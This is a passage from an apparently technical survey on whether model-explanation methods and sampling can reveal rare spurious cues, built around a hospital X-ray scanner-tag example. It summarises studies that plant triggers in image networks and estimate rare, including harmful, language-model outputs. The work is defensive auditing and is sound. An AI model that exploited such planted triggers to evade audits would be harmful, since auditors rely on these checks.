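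In the zebra test, the watermark began to stand out clearly when about 15% of the training zebras had one, but every test image in the tables had a watermark. The tables can therefore reveal moderate reliance on a known cue, but the test doesn't establish whether they would draw attention to a cue found in only ten of 10,000 images.

Hinns and Martens also used photographs in which each action had a typical setting during training, such as rock walls for climbing. They compared a network trained on these photographs with one trained on more varied settings. The person should be the most important part of an action photograph, but ranked first in only one of the six tables, which covered three actions for each network. The network with more varied training gave the person more importance for all three actions and generally gave less to rock, water and sea. A high score for "rock" is suspicious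 by itself, so the problem could be noticed without test images from unusual settings. However, these backgrounds were common and had obvious names.

Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) separates strategies without needing names for them. It divides the directions in a hidden layer into several subspaces and splits each heatmap into one part per subspace. It favors subspaces that are highly relevant to some inputs over ones that are slightly relevant to all. This should help it find a strong, rare cue, and the cue doesn't have to appear in a minimum number of images. But the user must choose the number of subspaces, and if there are only a few, common patterns may fill them and leave out the tag. Someone must then interpret each subspace by looking at the images for which it is most relevant.

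### Importance within a subgroup

The hospital can also first divide the X-rays into subgroups and then compute an ordinary importance ranking for each. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 images come from the scanner that prints tags, and ten of those have a tag. The share of images with a tag rises from 0.1% to 5%. By the formula 2wp(1 − p), the tag's mean absolute Shapley value rises from 0.01 to 0.475, while a front view still scores 0.25 if half of the 200 images are front views. The tag now ranks first, as it would in any subgroup of up to about 389 images that contained all ten tagged ones.

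Someone must choose the subgroups, and the hospital must have recorded the property that defines them. Dividing by scanner works here, but dividing by age or sex would leave the tag almost as rare within each subgroup as before.

A subgroup can also be too pure. If it contains only the ten tagged images, p is 1 and the formula gives zero, because every comparison image also has the tag. Taking the comparison images from the whole sample restores the tag's score of 4.995 in each tagged image.

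Small subgroups also give uncertain rankings. If the 200 images are a random sample of the scanner's output, the share with a tag has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the tag's importance is roughly 0.20 to 0.75, so the tag might not really outrank the front view. If the hospital divides its images by ten scanners, five departments and two views, it gets 100 rankings based on an average of 100 images each, and a feature could come first in some of them by chance.

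*Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) provides confidence intervals and significance tests for a related score. They account for error from the limited number of observations and from using only a random selection of feature sets. The hospital could apply the procedure to the patients in one subgroup, but the score describes the population rather than a particular network. It measures how much a feature adds to the best possible prediction, averaged over sets of other features.

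This difference could help in checking a suspected cue. If the tag is unrelated to the disease and to the other features, its population importance is zero, however much the network relies on it. A feature that is important to the network but not in the population is a good candidate for a spurious cue. But if the tag is related to the disease in the hospital's own data, both scores would be positive. Williamson and Feng's intervals also rely on large samples, and ten tagged images are probably too few.

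## Tests with cues nobody suspected

In many reported successes of explanation methods, including those of Delzer and Bender, the researchers already knew or suspected the cue. A hospital that buys the X-ray network doesn't know which cue to look for.

Several experiments test whether explanations would alert people to a cue they don't suspect, or at least point to the right part of the input. Nearly all the planted cues were common, so these experiments test unknown cues rather than rare ones.

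### Three planted cues and three kinds of explanation

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on a cue and examined whether explanations would reveal it. They used X-rays of hands sorted into five stages of development, X-rays of knees sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added either an easily visible cue (a hospital tag or vertical stripes) or one that is hard to see (a blurred background) to the images of one class.

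The cue appeared in every image of its class. If the classes were equally large, it was in about 20% of the X-rays and 10% of the dog photographs, making it at least 100 times as common as the scanner tag.

To confirm that a network relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class. They called a network normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and cue.

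They then tested three kinds of explanation:

- Four attribution methods produce heatmaps. The gradient method measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients adds it up along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals while it calculates the gradient.
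- TCAV measures the network's sensitivity to concepts that the user chooses. For the hand X-rays, these were six parts of the hand that radiologists examine, along with the planted cues.
- Training-point ranking estimates which training images most influenced the network's error on a given test image.

Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps using a standard measure of visual similarity that gives identical pictures a score of 1. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They compared some heatmaps with an ideal one that highlights only the cue. The table shows the range of average scores across the four attribution methods and three datasets.

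| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Relying network on images with the cue, and the ideal heatmap | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Relying and normal networks on images without the cue | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |
| Relying and normal networks on images with the cue | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |
| Normal network on images with the cue, and the ideal heatmap | 0.41–0.81 | – |

The first row covers the case where someone knows the cue and opens an image that contains it. The heatmaps usually highlighted the tag and the stripes but did not reliably highlight the blurred background. The blur result is less certain than it looks, because another table in the paper's appendix gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hand X-rays.

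The second row is for someone who sees only images without the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not reveal the tag or the stripes. This seems right, but the scores are weak evidence for it. Except with guided backpropagation, the scores for the tag were between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the heatmaps of ordinary images differed between the two kinds of network. Two normal networks might differ just as much, but the researchers do not report that comparison.

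TCAV gave a similar result. When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as concepts, the scores showed that the network relied on them, but the scores for the blur did not. When they tested only the six parts of the hand, they found no significant difference between normal networks and those that relied on a cue. A radiologist who tested only medical concepts would therefore have had no warning that a network relied on one of these cues.

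Training-point ranking worked if the test image contained the cue, because the top-ranked training images then tended to contain it too. But the user would have to pick such an image and notice the pattern. A common measure of these rankings is the share of top images that belong to the same class as the test image. This share rose in networks that relied on a cue, so it could make a faulty network look more trustworthy.

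The researchers also tested the segmentation step of ACE, which finds concepts without suggestions from a user. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur. At that rate, it would isolate the scanner tag in two or three of the hospital's ten tagged images.

### False alarms

The networks in the last row of the table did not rely on the tag, but their heatmaps still highlighted it when it was in the image. On the dog photographs, gradient heatmaps had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal heatmap when the network ignored the tag and 0.71 when it relied on the tag. Someone who saw a bright tag in such a heatmap could not have told whether the network relied on it.

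Guided backpropagation came closest to the ideal heatmap for networks that relied on the tag, but it also produced some of the strongest false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that methods of this type are insensitive to what a network's later layers have learned. Such a method might highlight a tag mainly because the tag has sharp edges.

Some of the false alarms may have been real but weak effects. A normal network could switch its answer on up to 10% of images, and its probabilities could shift on many more. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) reports a related result for a network trained to recognise emotions in speech. An explanation gave some importance to an added cough even when the network had trained on clean recordings. The researchers think this is reasonable, because the training data probably contained very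 few coughs and the sound may have disturbed the network.

TCAV produced no such false alarms in the 2022 study, but they are a serious problem for anyone using heatmaps to look for rare cues. Methods that pick out unusual heatmaps would also pick out images with harmless marks, and these could easily outnumber the images with the scanner tag.

### What people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge networks that classified dog breeds. About a quarter were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter were unfamiliar with the field. Adebayo's team warned one group about possible spurious cues but did not warn the other. Participants saw one kind of explanation, or only the network's predictions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings.

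| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Relying network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Relying network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People clearly rejected the faulty network only when they had both a warning and TCAV scores. Those who were warned but saw only its predictions still gave it a 4.

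The explanations gave a little help to people who had no warning. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3 without lowering that of the normal one, so participants may have noticed something was odd. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital with that level of doubt might still install the network.

A rare cue would probably be harder to notice. If the hospital's staff looked at 50 random heatmaps from the 10,000, they would have about a 5% chance of seeing at least one tagged image, so their position is closest to that of someone who sees only images without the cue. The networks in the study had learned their cue from hundreds of images or more. A network that learned the tag from only ten images might rely on it less, and its heatmaps for untagged images might differ even less from those of a normal network.

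### Information that people cannot see

An explanation could contain evidence of a cue that people don't recognise. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the person with a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train the classifier to tell, from a single explanation, whether a network relied on the cue. They then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, using new images. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and guessing would give 50%.

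The images came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. The cue was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or random noise over the whole image. The researchers linked the cue to one class of shapes and chose its intensity so that networks would rely on it strongly. They do not say in the main text how common the cue was, but a cue linked to one of a few shapes is unlikely to have been rare.

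| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Most influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The most surprising results were for images that lacked the cue and came from classes with no link to it. On 3dshapes, the classifier was correct roughly 98% to 100% of the time from heatmaps of these images, even though the researchers saw nothing in them that would alert a person. On dSprites, it was correct 59% to 69% of the time. Learning the cue had apparently changed how the networks processed unrelated images.

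This partly contradicts Adebayo and colleagues, because the explanations contained evidence of the unknown cue. But the cue was unknown only to an imagined human user. The classifier had trained on explanations from 70 networks with the same cue, so the hospital could use this method only if it already knew about the tag and could train dozens of networks with it. A classifier trained on many different cues might recognise a new one, but the experiment did not test that.

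Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity scores in the earlier study. They made artificial heatmaps, some of pure noise and others perfect. When they compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network on images without the cue, the similarity was 0.996 for noise and 0.991 for the perfect heatmaps. Their own score was 51% for noise and 82% for the perfect heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had found almost no similarity between two random images. The similarity measure seems to depend heavily on how researchers prepare the heatmaps, so its absolute values mean little without a baseline. The results of the user study do not depend on this measure.

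### Forcing a network to use a known feature

To judge a heatmap against an ideal one, researchers must know exactly what the network uses, which is hard to establish even for a planted cue. For example, a network could use both the tag and the bones in an X-ray, and a heatmap that highlighted both would then be correct.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this problem by making a known alteration the only part of an image that predicts its label. They collected photographs of pairs of bird species and replaced the labels with random ones. They then altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or changing the brightness of one region. A network can do better than chance on new images only by using the alteration, so nearly all the attribution in a correct heatmap should fall inside the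 altered region.

The alteration was in about half of all images, making it 500 times as common as the scanner tag. This was an easy case because the cue was common and there was nothing else to learn.

The researchers trained 100 networks, and 70% of them reached more than 95% accuracy. None of five attribution methods consistently placed nearly all the attribution in the right region for these networks. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in the right regions, which covered 40% of the image. Heatmaps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a network can use either. A heatmap for a "no disease" answer might therefore fail to show that the network had relied on a missing tag.

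Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the alterations were. A good method should give an alteration the same attribution at every level of visibility, as long as the network relies on it equally. SHAP gave a watermark more attribution as it became more visible, and the other methods showed no consistent pattern. This is a problem because people need explanations most for cues they would otherwise overlook.

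They ran similar tests on beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, so nearly every review contained the cue. The network was right more than 97% of the time, so it must have used the articles. The researchers tested attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to a network's summary of the text. Some people read these weights as attribution scores, yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

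In another version, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label. The useless articles in the first half still received 12.6% of the attention on average over 11 training runs, compared with 12.0% for those in the second half, which is another kind of false alarm.

Rationale models did better. One part of such a model selects a few words, and another predicts the label from only those words. When all the articles matched the label, nearly all these models selected them almost perfectly. When only half of the articles did, some models also selected useless ones. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) reports that the selection process can also create spurious correlations, even if the dataset has none.

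Zhou and colleagues recommend that before developers explain the real network, they train another one that must use a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights it. A hospital worried about rare cues could run this test with a small mark in ten of its 10,000 images instead of half of them. Before checking the method, it would have to confirm that the network had learned the mark.

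### What attribution scores cannot settle

These failures could be faults of particular methods. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some questions are beyond a whole family of them, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. The theorem has four premises:

- The method is complete. Its scores for an input x add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline: Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].
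- The method is linear. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around its value in x, and the baseline includes some values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The possible models are varied enough. For any behaviour within that range, they include models that behave this way there and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

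Suppose a user wants to know whether the model responds to small changes in a feature and relies only on the feature's score. Sensitivity is the probability that the user correctly answers "yes" when the model does respond, and specificity is the probability of correctly answering "no" when it doesn't. Both refer to the worst case among all the possible models. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

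Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, which is also 1. The score therefore can't guarantee a better result than guessing.

For example, if a model has only one feature, that feature's score is f(x) − E[f(X)]. Let x be 0.1, let the baseline be spread evenly from −1 to 1, and suppose the user asks about changes of up to 0.2. One model outputs 0 everywhere between −0.1 and 0.3 and averages −1.25 over the rest of the range. Its overall average is −1, so the feature scores 1 even though small changes in it don't affect the output. Another model rises steeply through 0 at x and has an overall average of 0, so its feature scores 0 even though small changes in it affect the output strongly. The score mixes the model's behaviour near x with its behaviour far away, and the user can't separate the two.

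The theorem covers two practical questions. One is whether the output changes at all when a feature changes slightly, which matters for identifying spurious cues. The other is whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, which matters to someone who wants to know how to get a loan approved. The scores are defined to divide among the features the difference between this output and the average output, and the theorem doesn't affect that use.

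The theorem also doesn't apply to a feature with only two values, such as "tag present", because such a feature can't change slightly. It therefore doesn't affect the earlier calculations for the tag as a named feature. Pixel brightness can vary continuously, so heatmaps are more vulnerable. The theorem concerns the score for a single input, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a ring-shaped example to prove that Shapley values can be misleading for every input in a dataset.

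Because a worst-case result doesn't imply that the scores are usually wrong, Bilodeau and colleagues also examined average cases. For models of the form ax^n − x with random a, they prove that under certain conditions the sign of the score gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing on both questions in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

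The researchers planted no cue in these experiments, so there is no cue prevalence to report. For images, they tested single pixels, and changing one pixel slightly has little effect on most networks. A heatmap could rank these small effects poorly and still reveal a tag that covers 200 pixels.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define their question precisely and then answer it by running the model on many altered inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ. With n random changes, the researchers' test never gives a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

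1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 runs give a sensitivity of 90%, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. In the researchers' example, a ten-pixel watermark requires about 20,000 runs, so testing every possible pattern on 200 pixels is infeasible. Someone who knows what the tag looks like can run each image once with it and once without it, so repeated runs are excellent for checking a suspected cue but poor for discovering one.

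### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer results mostly show that explanations can locate a common cue in inputs that contain it. In the audio study, the explanation method found the added coughs with an average AUC of 0.92 when the emotion classifier had learned to rely on them. The researchers argue that this would expose the problem to a developer who didn't know about it. But they could measure success only on recordings with a cough, and a developer whose recordings rarely contained one would first have to come across such a recording.

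*UNMASK* makes more progress with unknown cues. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that detects it in any text. The software keeps patterns that are significantly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. It then has a language model rewrite texts to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and measures how the classifier's probabilities change. This is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, but it adds a search for candidate patterns.

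The researchers applied the method to BERT and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, on the task of deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. Without human suggestions, the search identified negation words and words shared by both sentences as cues, both of which people had already documented. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on six, so a network doesn't necessarily use a pattern that exists in the data. For networks that classify reviews as positive or negative, the method found no pattern that they used.

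The search would probably fail for a cue as rare as the scanner tag. It used 5,000 training examples, and a cue with a prevalence of 0.1% would appear in about five of them. If the software split those five evenly, each half would have two or three. Even if three examples all had one particular label out of three equally common ones, the probability of that by chance would be 1 in 27. This evidence is too weak to survive a correction for testing many patterns, and the method also discards patterns that occur in too few examples.

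*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* reports that an automatic search of a vision transformer's internal connections identified graffiti as a cue for freight cars and bird feeders as a cue for hummingbirds. Nobody planted these cues, so the researchers did not control how common they were. Earlier work had already found both, so they are good checks on the method but not new discoveries.

None of these studies repeats the 2022 user study with a current model, and BERT and RoBERTa are years old. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders.

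Another approach needs no inputs. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines how a network's parameters change during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). It proves that, under certain assumptions, the main directions of change reveal a spurious factor that nobody has named. This could in principle work even if the evaluation sample contained no tagged X-rays. But the proof requires the spurious factor to dominate the change, and ten tagged images among thousands would probably contribute too little to do that.

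## What a finite sample can rule out

If none of the hospital's 10,000 X-rays had a tag, no summary computed from them, whether an average, tree, concept list or group of heatmaps, could show what the network does when a tag is present. The hospital can still work out how likely a random sample is to contain a cue of a given prevalence, and how common the cue could be if the sample doesn't contain it.

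### The chance of meeting a rare cue

Let p be the cue's prevalence, and draw n inputs at random. The chance that none of them contains the cue is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The scanner tag appears in 0.1% of inputs. Someone who reads 100 explanations has a 9.5% chance of seeing it, and needs to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. At two minutes each, that would take 100 hours. Software can process the whole sample, but even 10,000 inputs may be too few for rarer cues.

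| Prevalence | Chance of a case in 100 inputs | Chance of a case in 10,000 inputs | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.99% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 63% | 30,000 |
| 0.005% | 0.5% | 39% | 60,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 300,000 |

Yang and colleagues found, using their strongest noise pattern, that networks can learn cues as rare as the one in the third row. More than half of random samples of 10,000 images would contain no example of such a cue.

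### What it means to find nothing

The same formula works in reverse. If a cue had prevalence p, a sample of n inputs would miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 random inputs contain no case, the prevalence is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

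The 95% means that if the prevalence were above 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 would contain at least one case at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the prevalence is below 0.1%, which also depends on how plausible such a cue was before anyone looked.

A bound of 0.1% may not be reassuring, because a hospital group that reads a million X-rays a year could still have 1,000 tagged ones. The bound also limits only how often the cue appears, not how strongly the network responds to it.

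The rule depends on three assumptions. The first is that the inputs are a random, independent sample. If 3,000 X-rays come from 300 patients with ten images each, and a patient's images either all have a tag or all lack one, the sample is equivalent to only 300 independent observations. The bound is then 1%.

The second assumption is that inputs in deployment have the same distribution as the sample. A bound of 0.1% from the old hospital does not apply to a new one whose scanners print the tag on 30% of images.

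The third is that the reader of the explanations recognises the cue whenever it appears. If they recognise it with probability r each time, the bound becomes 3/(rn). Adebayo and colleagues found that one segmentation method isolated a planted tag in only 25% of images. With r at 0.25, finding nothing in 3,000 inputs gives a bound of 0.4%. If the explanation never shows the cue, r is zero and there is no bound.

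### Synthesising inputs

Generating inputs is one way to look beyond the sample. The software can start from a random image, calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the score for "disease", and adjust the pixels to raise the score. After many steps, the image should contain whatever raises the score most. A feature's prevalence does not directly affect this process. If the log-odds are a sum of separate contributions, the highest possible score includes the tag's full contribution of 5, even if no image in the sample has a tag.

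An unrestricted search tends to produce patterns that look like noise to people. Researchers therefore limit the search to smoother or more natural images, and different limits produce different pictures of the same cue.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether such pictures help people find unknown triggers. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and planted 12 triggers by training it further on altered data:

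- Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog".
- Four were visual styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain.
- Four were ordinary objects. For example, the researchers relabelled some photographs that contained a fork as "cicada".

They altered one in 3,000 images for each patch or style and relabelled about one in 1,500 for each object. Unlike most cues planted in earlier tests, these were rarer in training than the scanner tag is in the hospital's sample, but the network still learned them. On validation images, the patches produced the intended wrong answer 92% to 98% of the time, the styles 82% to 100% and the objects 31% to 43%.

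Casper and colleagues used nine synthesis methods to make pictures of each trigger and showed them to 1,000 people. Each person saw pictures from one method, or from all nine together, and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none generally worked for the styles. Using all nine together gave the best average, but not by a statistically significant margin.

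These results are modest, but the task was hard because the methods received no images with the trigger. The researchers also tested 16 attribution methods on images that did contain a patch, and most highlighted it little or no better than a simple edge detector.

The hospital's task would be harder in some ways. The participants chose from a list that included the right trigger, but the hospital would have no list of possible cues. Someone might see a pale smudge in the corner of a synthesised X-ray and not realise that it represents a tag. The software was also given the class each trigger produced. The hospital wouldn't have that information, but with only two classes it could easily search for both. Casper and colleagues warn that planted triggers tend to have an unusually strong link to the output, so real faults may be harder to find.

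One new method makes the pictures easier to interpret by using natural images, which people can name more easily than synthetic patterns. It creates a synthetic patch, searches a collection of natural images for those that produce similar activity inside the network, and keeps the ones that best fool the network when pasted onto other images. But it could show a scanner tag only if the collection contained something like it.

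### Changing an image until the answer changes

A counterfactual image starts from a real X-ray, whereas synthesis can produce an image that looks nothing like one. Delzer and Bender describe the aim as finding the smallest change that would flip the network's decision, so that comparing the original and altered images reveals a feature the network relies on.

A search for the smallest change that flips the model's answer could expose the tag even without any tagged images. Adding the tag is enough to flip the answer for many untagged X-rays, and it is a small change compared with drawing a convincing pneumonia, so the search may well find it.

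Whether the search finds the tag depends on which changes the software can make. If it can change any pixel, the smallest change is often a faint pattern that people can't see or interpret. Many methods avoid this by using a generative model, which has learned from examples to produce realistic images. If those examples were the hospital's 10,000 untagged X-rays, the generative model may be unable to draw a tag. The counterfactual would then show a different way to flip the answer, perhaps a real sign of disease, and the network would look sound. A generative model trained on X-rays from many hospitals would be more likely to produce the tag.

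The software also usually stops at one successful change per image. If widening the heart's outline takes a smaller change than adding a tag, the tag won't appear for that image. Asking for several different counterfactuals would help, but there would be more pictures to inspect.

Delzer and Bender's best evidence is about repairing networks that rely on spurious cues. Of the methods they compared, counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds counterfactual images to the training data, was the most consistently effective. It was also the only one that did not need labels showing which images contain the cue. However, the cues in their datasets were common, so the result doesn't establish that counterfactuals would uncover a cue that is missing from the available data.

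### Weakening what the verified data never use

A hospital could also try to make the network safer without finding the cue. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, consider a user who receives a network from someone else and has only a small set of clean images. The network classifies these images correctly and the explanations look right, but it may still have internal units that respond to a cue the images don't contain.

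Their method keeps the parts of the network that the clean images use and weakens the rest. It looks for a new network whose explanations on the clean images stay close to the original ones, while its response to every internal unit is as small as possible. Under some simplifying assumptions, the solution is to multiply the activation aᵢ of each unit by

cᵢ = E[aᵢ²] / (E[aᵢ²] + λ),

where E is the average over the clean images and λ sets the strength of the pruning. With λ = 1, a unit with an average squared activation of 9 keeps 90% of its output. A unit that responds only to the scanner tag has an average of zero, so the method switches it off completely.

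Averaging can hide a rare cue, but here it also helps to remove it. If ten tagged X-rays were among 10,000 images that the hospital had mistakenly approved, and the tag's unit had an activation of 2 in each of the ten, its average squared activation would be 0.004. The unit would keep only 0.4% of its output. If the log-odds rise in proportion to the unit's activation, the tag's effect would fall from 5 to 0.02. However, the formula would do the same to a unit that detects an equally rare but genuine sign of disease.

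A single unit often responds to several things, so switching it off can also remove something useful. Linhardt and colleagues therefore developed a second version that uses PCA to find the main directions in which the clean images' activations vary. It applies the same formula to those directions instead of to individual units.

Linhardt and colleagues tested both versions on images with no visible sign of the cue, then added the cue to every test image to see how much accuracy fell. The most relevant test used photographs of skin lesions, where about 1.5% of the training images in one class had a naturally occurring cue, a coloured patch. They refined the network with 700 clean images per class. The PCA version kept its accuracy on clean images and was the only method to raise accuracy on patched images by more than ten percentage points, though the network still responded to the patch.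 Ordinary further training on the same clean images barely changed accuracy on patched ones, much as Yang and colleagues had found for their noise patterns.

Grey frames surrounded 2.8% of mountain-bike photographs, and no method improved accuracy when every test image had the frame. The researchers suggest that the frame's effect was too small for the gain to outweigh the loss of useful features.

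The method also worked on text. The researchers added the same irrelevant sentence to 25% of the positive film reviews in a training set, then trained a language model to recognise positive reviews. When they added the sentence to every test review, accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. Pruning raised this to 88.8% and lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 92.4% to 90.1%. The added sentence was common in training, but the 2,000 reviews used for pruning came from data without it.

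The user has to choose λ without being able to measure the benefit. Linhardt and colleagues prune as strongly as they can while keeping the loss of accuracy on clean data within a set limit, usually 5%. They recommend a limit between 1% and 5%. For a medical network, even a 1% loss could be a lot to give up for protection against a cue that may not exist. A small clean sample makes the loss larger, because it is less likely to include every useful feature.

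An experiment with portraits shows which cases a pruned network might miss. The network had to recognise blond hair, and before pruning it treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair. Pruning reduced this effect and helped the network find more blond people among men and people wearing neckties. But the pruned network found fewer among people wearing hats and in blurry photographs, where the hair was hard to see and other cues had been useful.

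After pruning, the hospital still doesn't know what was removed. Linhardt and colleagues suggest running the original and pruned networks side by side after deployment and monitoring where they disagree. When the first tagged X-rays arrived, a large disagreement could lead someone to inspect them and find the tag. The hospital would have both protection and a way to find the cue, but it would have to wait for the cue to appear.

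### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

A language model may answer billions of requests, so an output that appears once in a million could occur thousands of times in use without appearing in a test. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that if an output is much rarer than one in n, a sample of n will almost always contain no examples of it. Seeing no examples then doesn't show whether the output's probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

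"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests methods for estimating how often a particular token will be a small language model's top prediction. The models had one, two or four layers, and the inputs were random strings of tokens with known frequencies, such as common English words in random order. The true probabilities, measured by running about 4.3 billion inputs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

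The first approach is importance sampling. The software draws inputs from a different distribution q, in which the rare output is more common, and corrects for this by weighting each input that triggers the output by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. Suppose a scanner code appears in one report in 1,000 and always triggers a certain output. If the software puts the code in half of its generated reports, each report that triggers the output counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Among 10,000 generated reports, about 5,000 would trigger the output instead of about ten, and the estimate would still be 5,000 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.1%. Nobody has to specify the code beforehand, because the software uses gradients to search for tokens that make the output more likely, but the search does have to find them.

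The second approach, activation extrapolation, runs ordinary inputs through the network instead of searching for inputs that produce the rare output. It splits each input's activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 1,000 inputs give a million artificial combinations. It then counts how many of these would produce the rare output. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

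Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better of the two. Wu and Hilton still see a use for activation extrapolation because importance sampling has to search for inputs that produce the rare output, and that search can be infeasible. Their example is a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate the output's probability by treating the function as random.

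Newer results make the choice of method less clear. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and inputs as Wu and Hilton and found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, partly because their scoring formula is undefined at zero. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest outputs.

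One method estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking the event into a series of more common steps. For example, a probability of one in a million can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The method starts with a set of activations and keeps those closest to producing the target token. It then makes slightly varied copies of the survivors and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each step.

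The new method was usually more accurate when Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more, activation extrapolation did better because it erred towards overestimates. A hospital that fears missing a dangerous output might therefore prefer activation extrapolation, even though it is usually less accurate.

The evidence is limited to models with at most four layers and inputs made of independent tokens. The method searches among activations, and some it finds may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu say their estimates are diagnostic evidence, not a safety certificate. They also mention 2026 work by Angell and colleagues that applies importance sampling to full responses. It steers a model towards harmful responses to a fixed request, then reweights the results to estimate how often the original model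 would give one.

### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with much larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A request that doesn't produce a behaviour in one test may still have a small chance of producing it in another. The paper calls this chance the request's elicitation probability and forecasts the highest elicitation probability among the requests in a large deployment.

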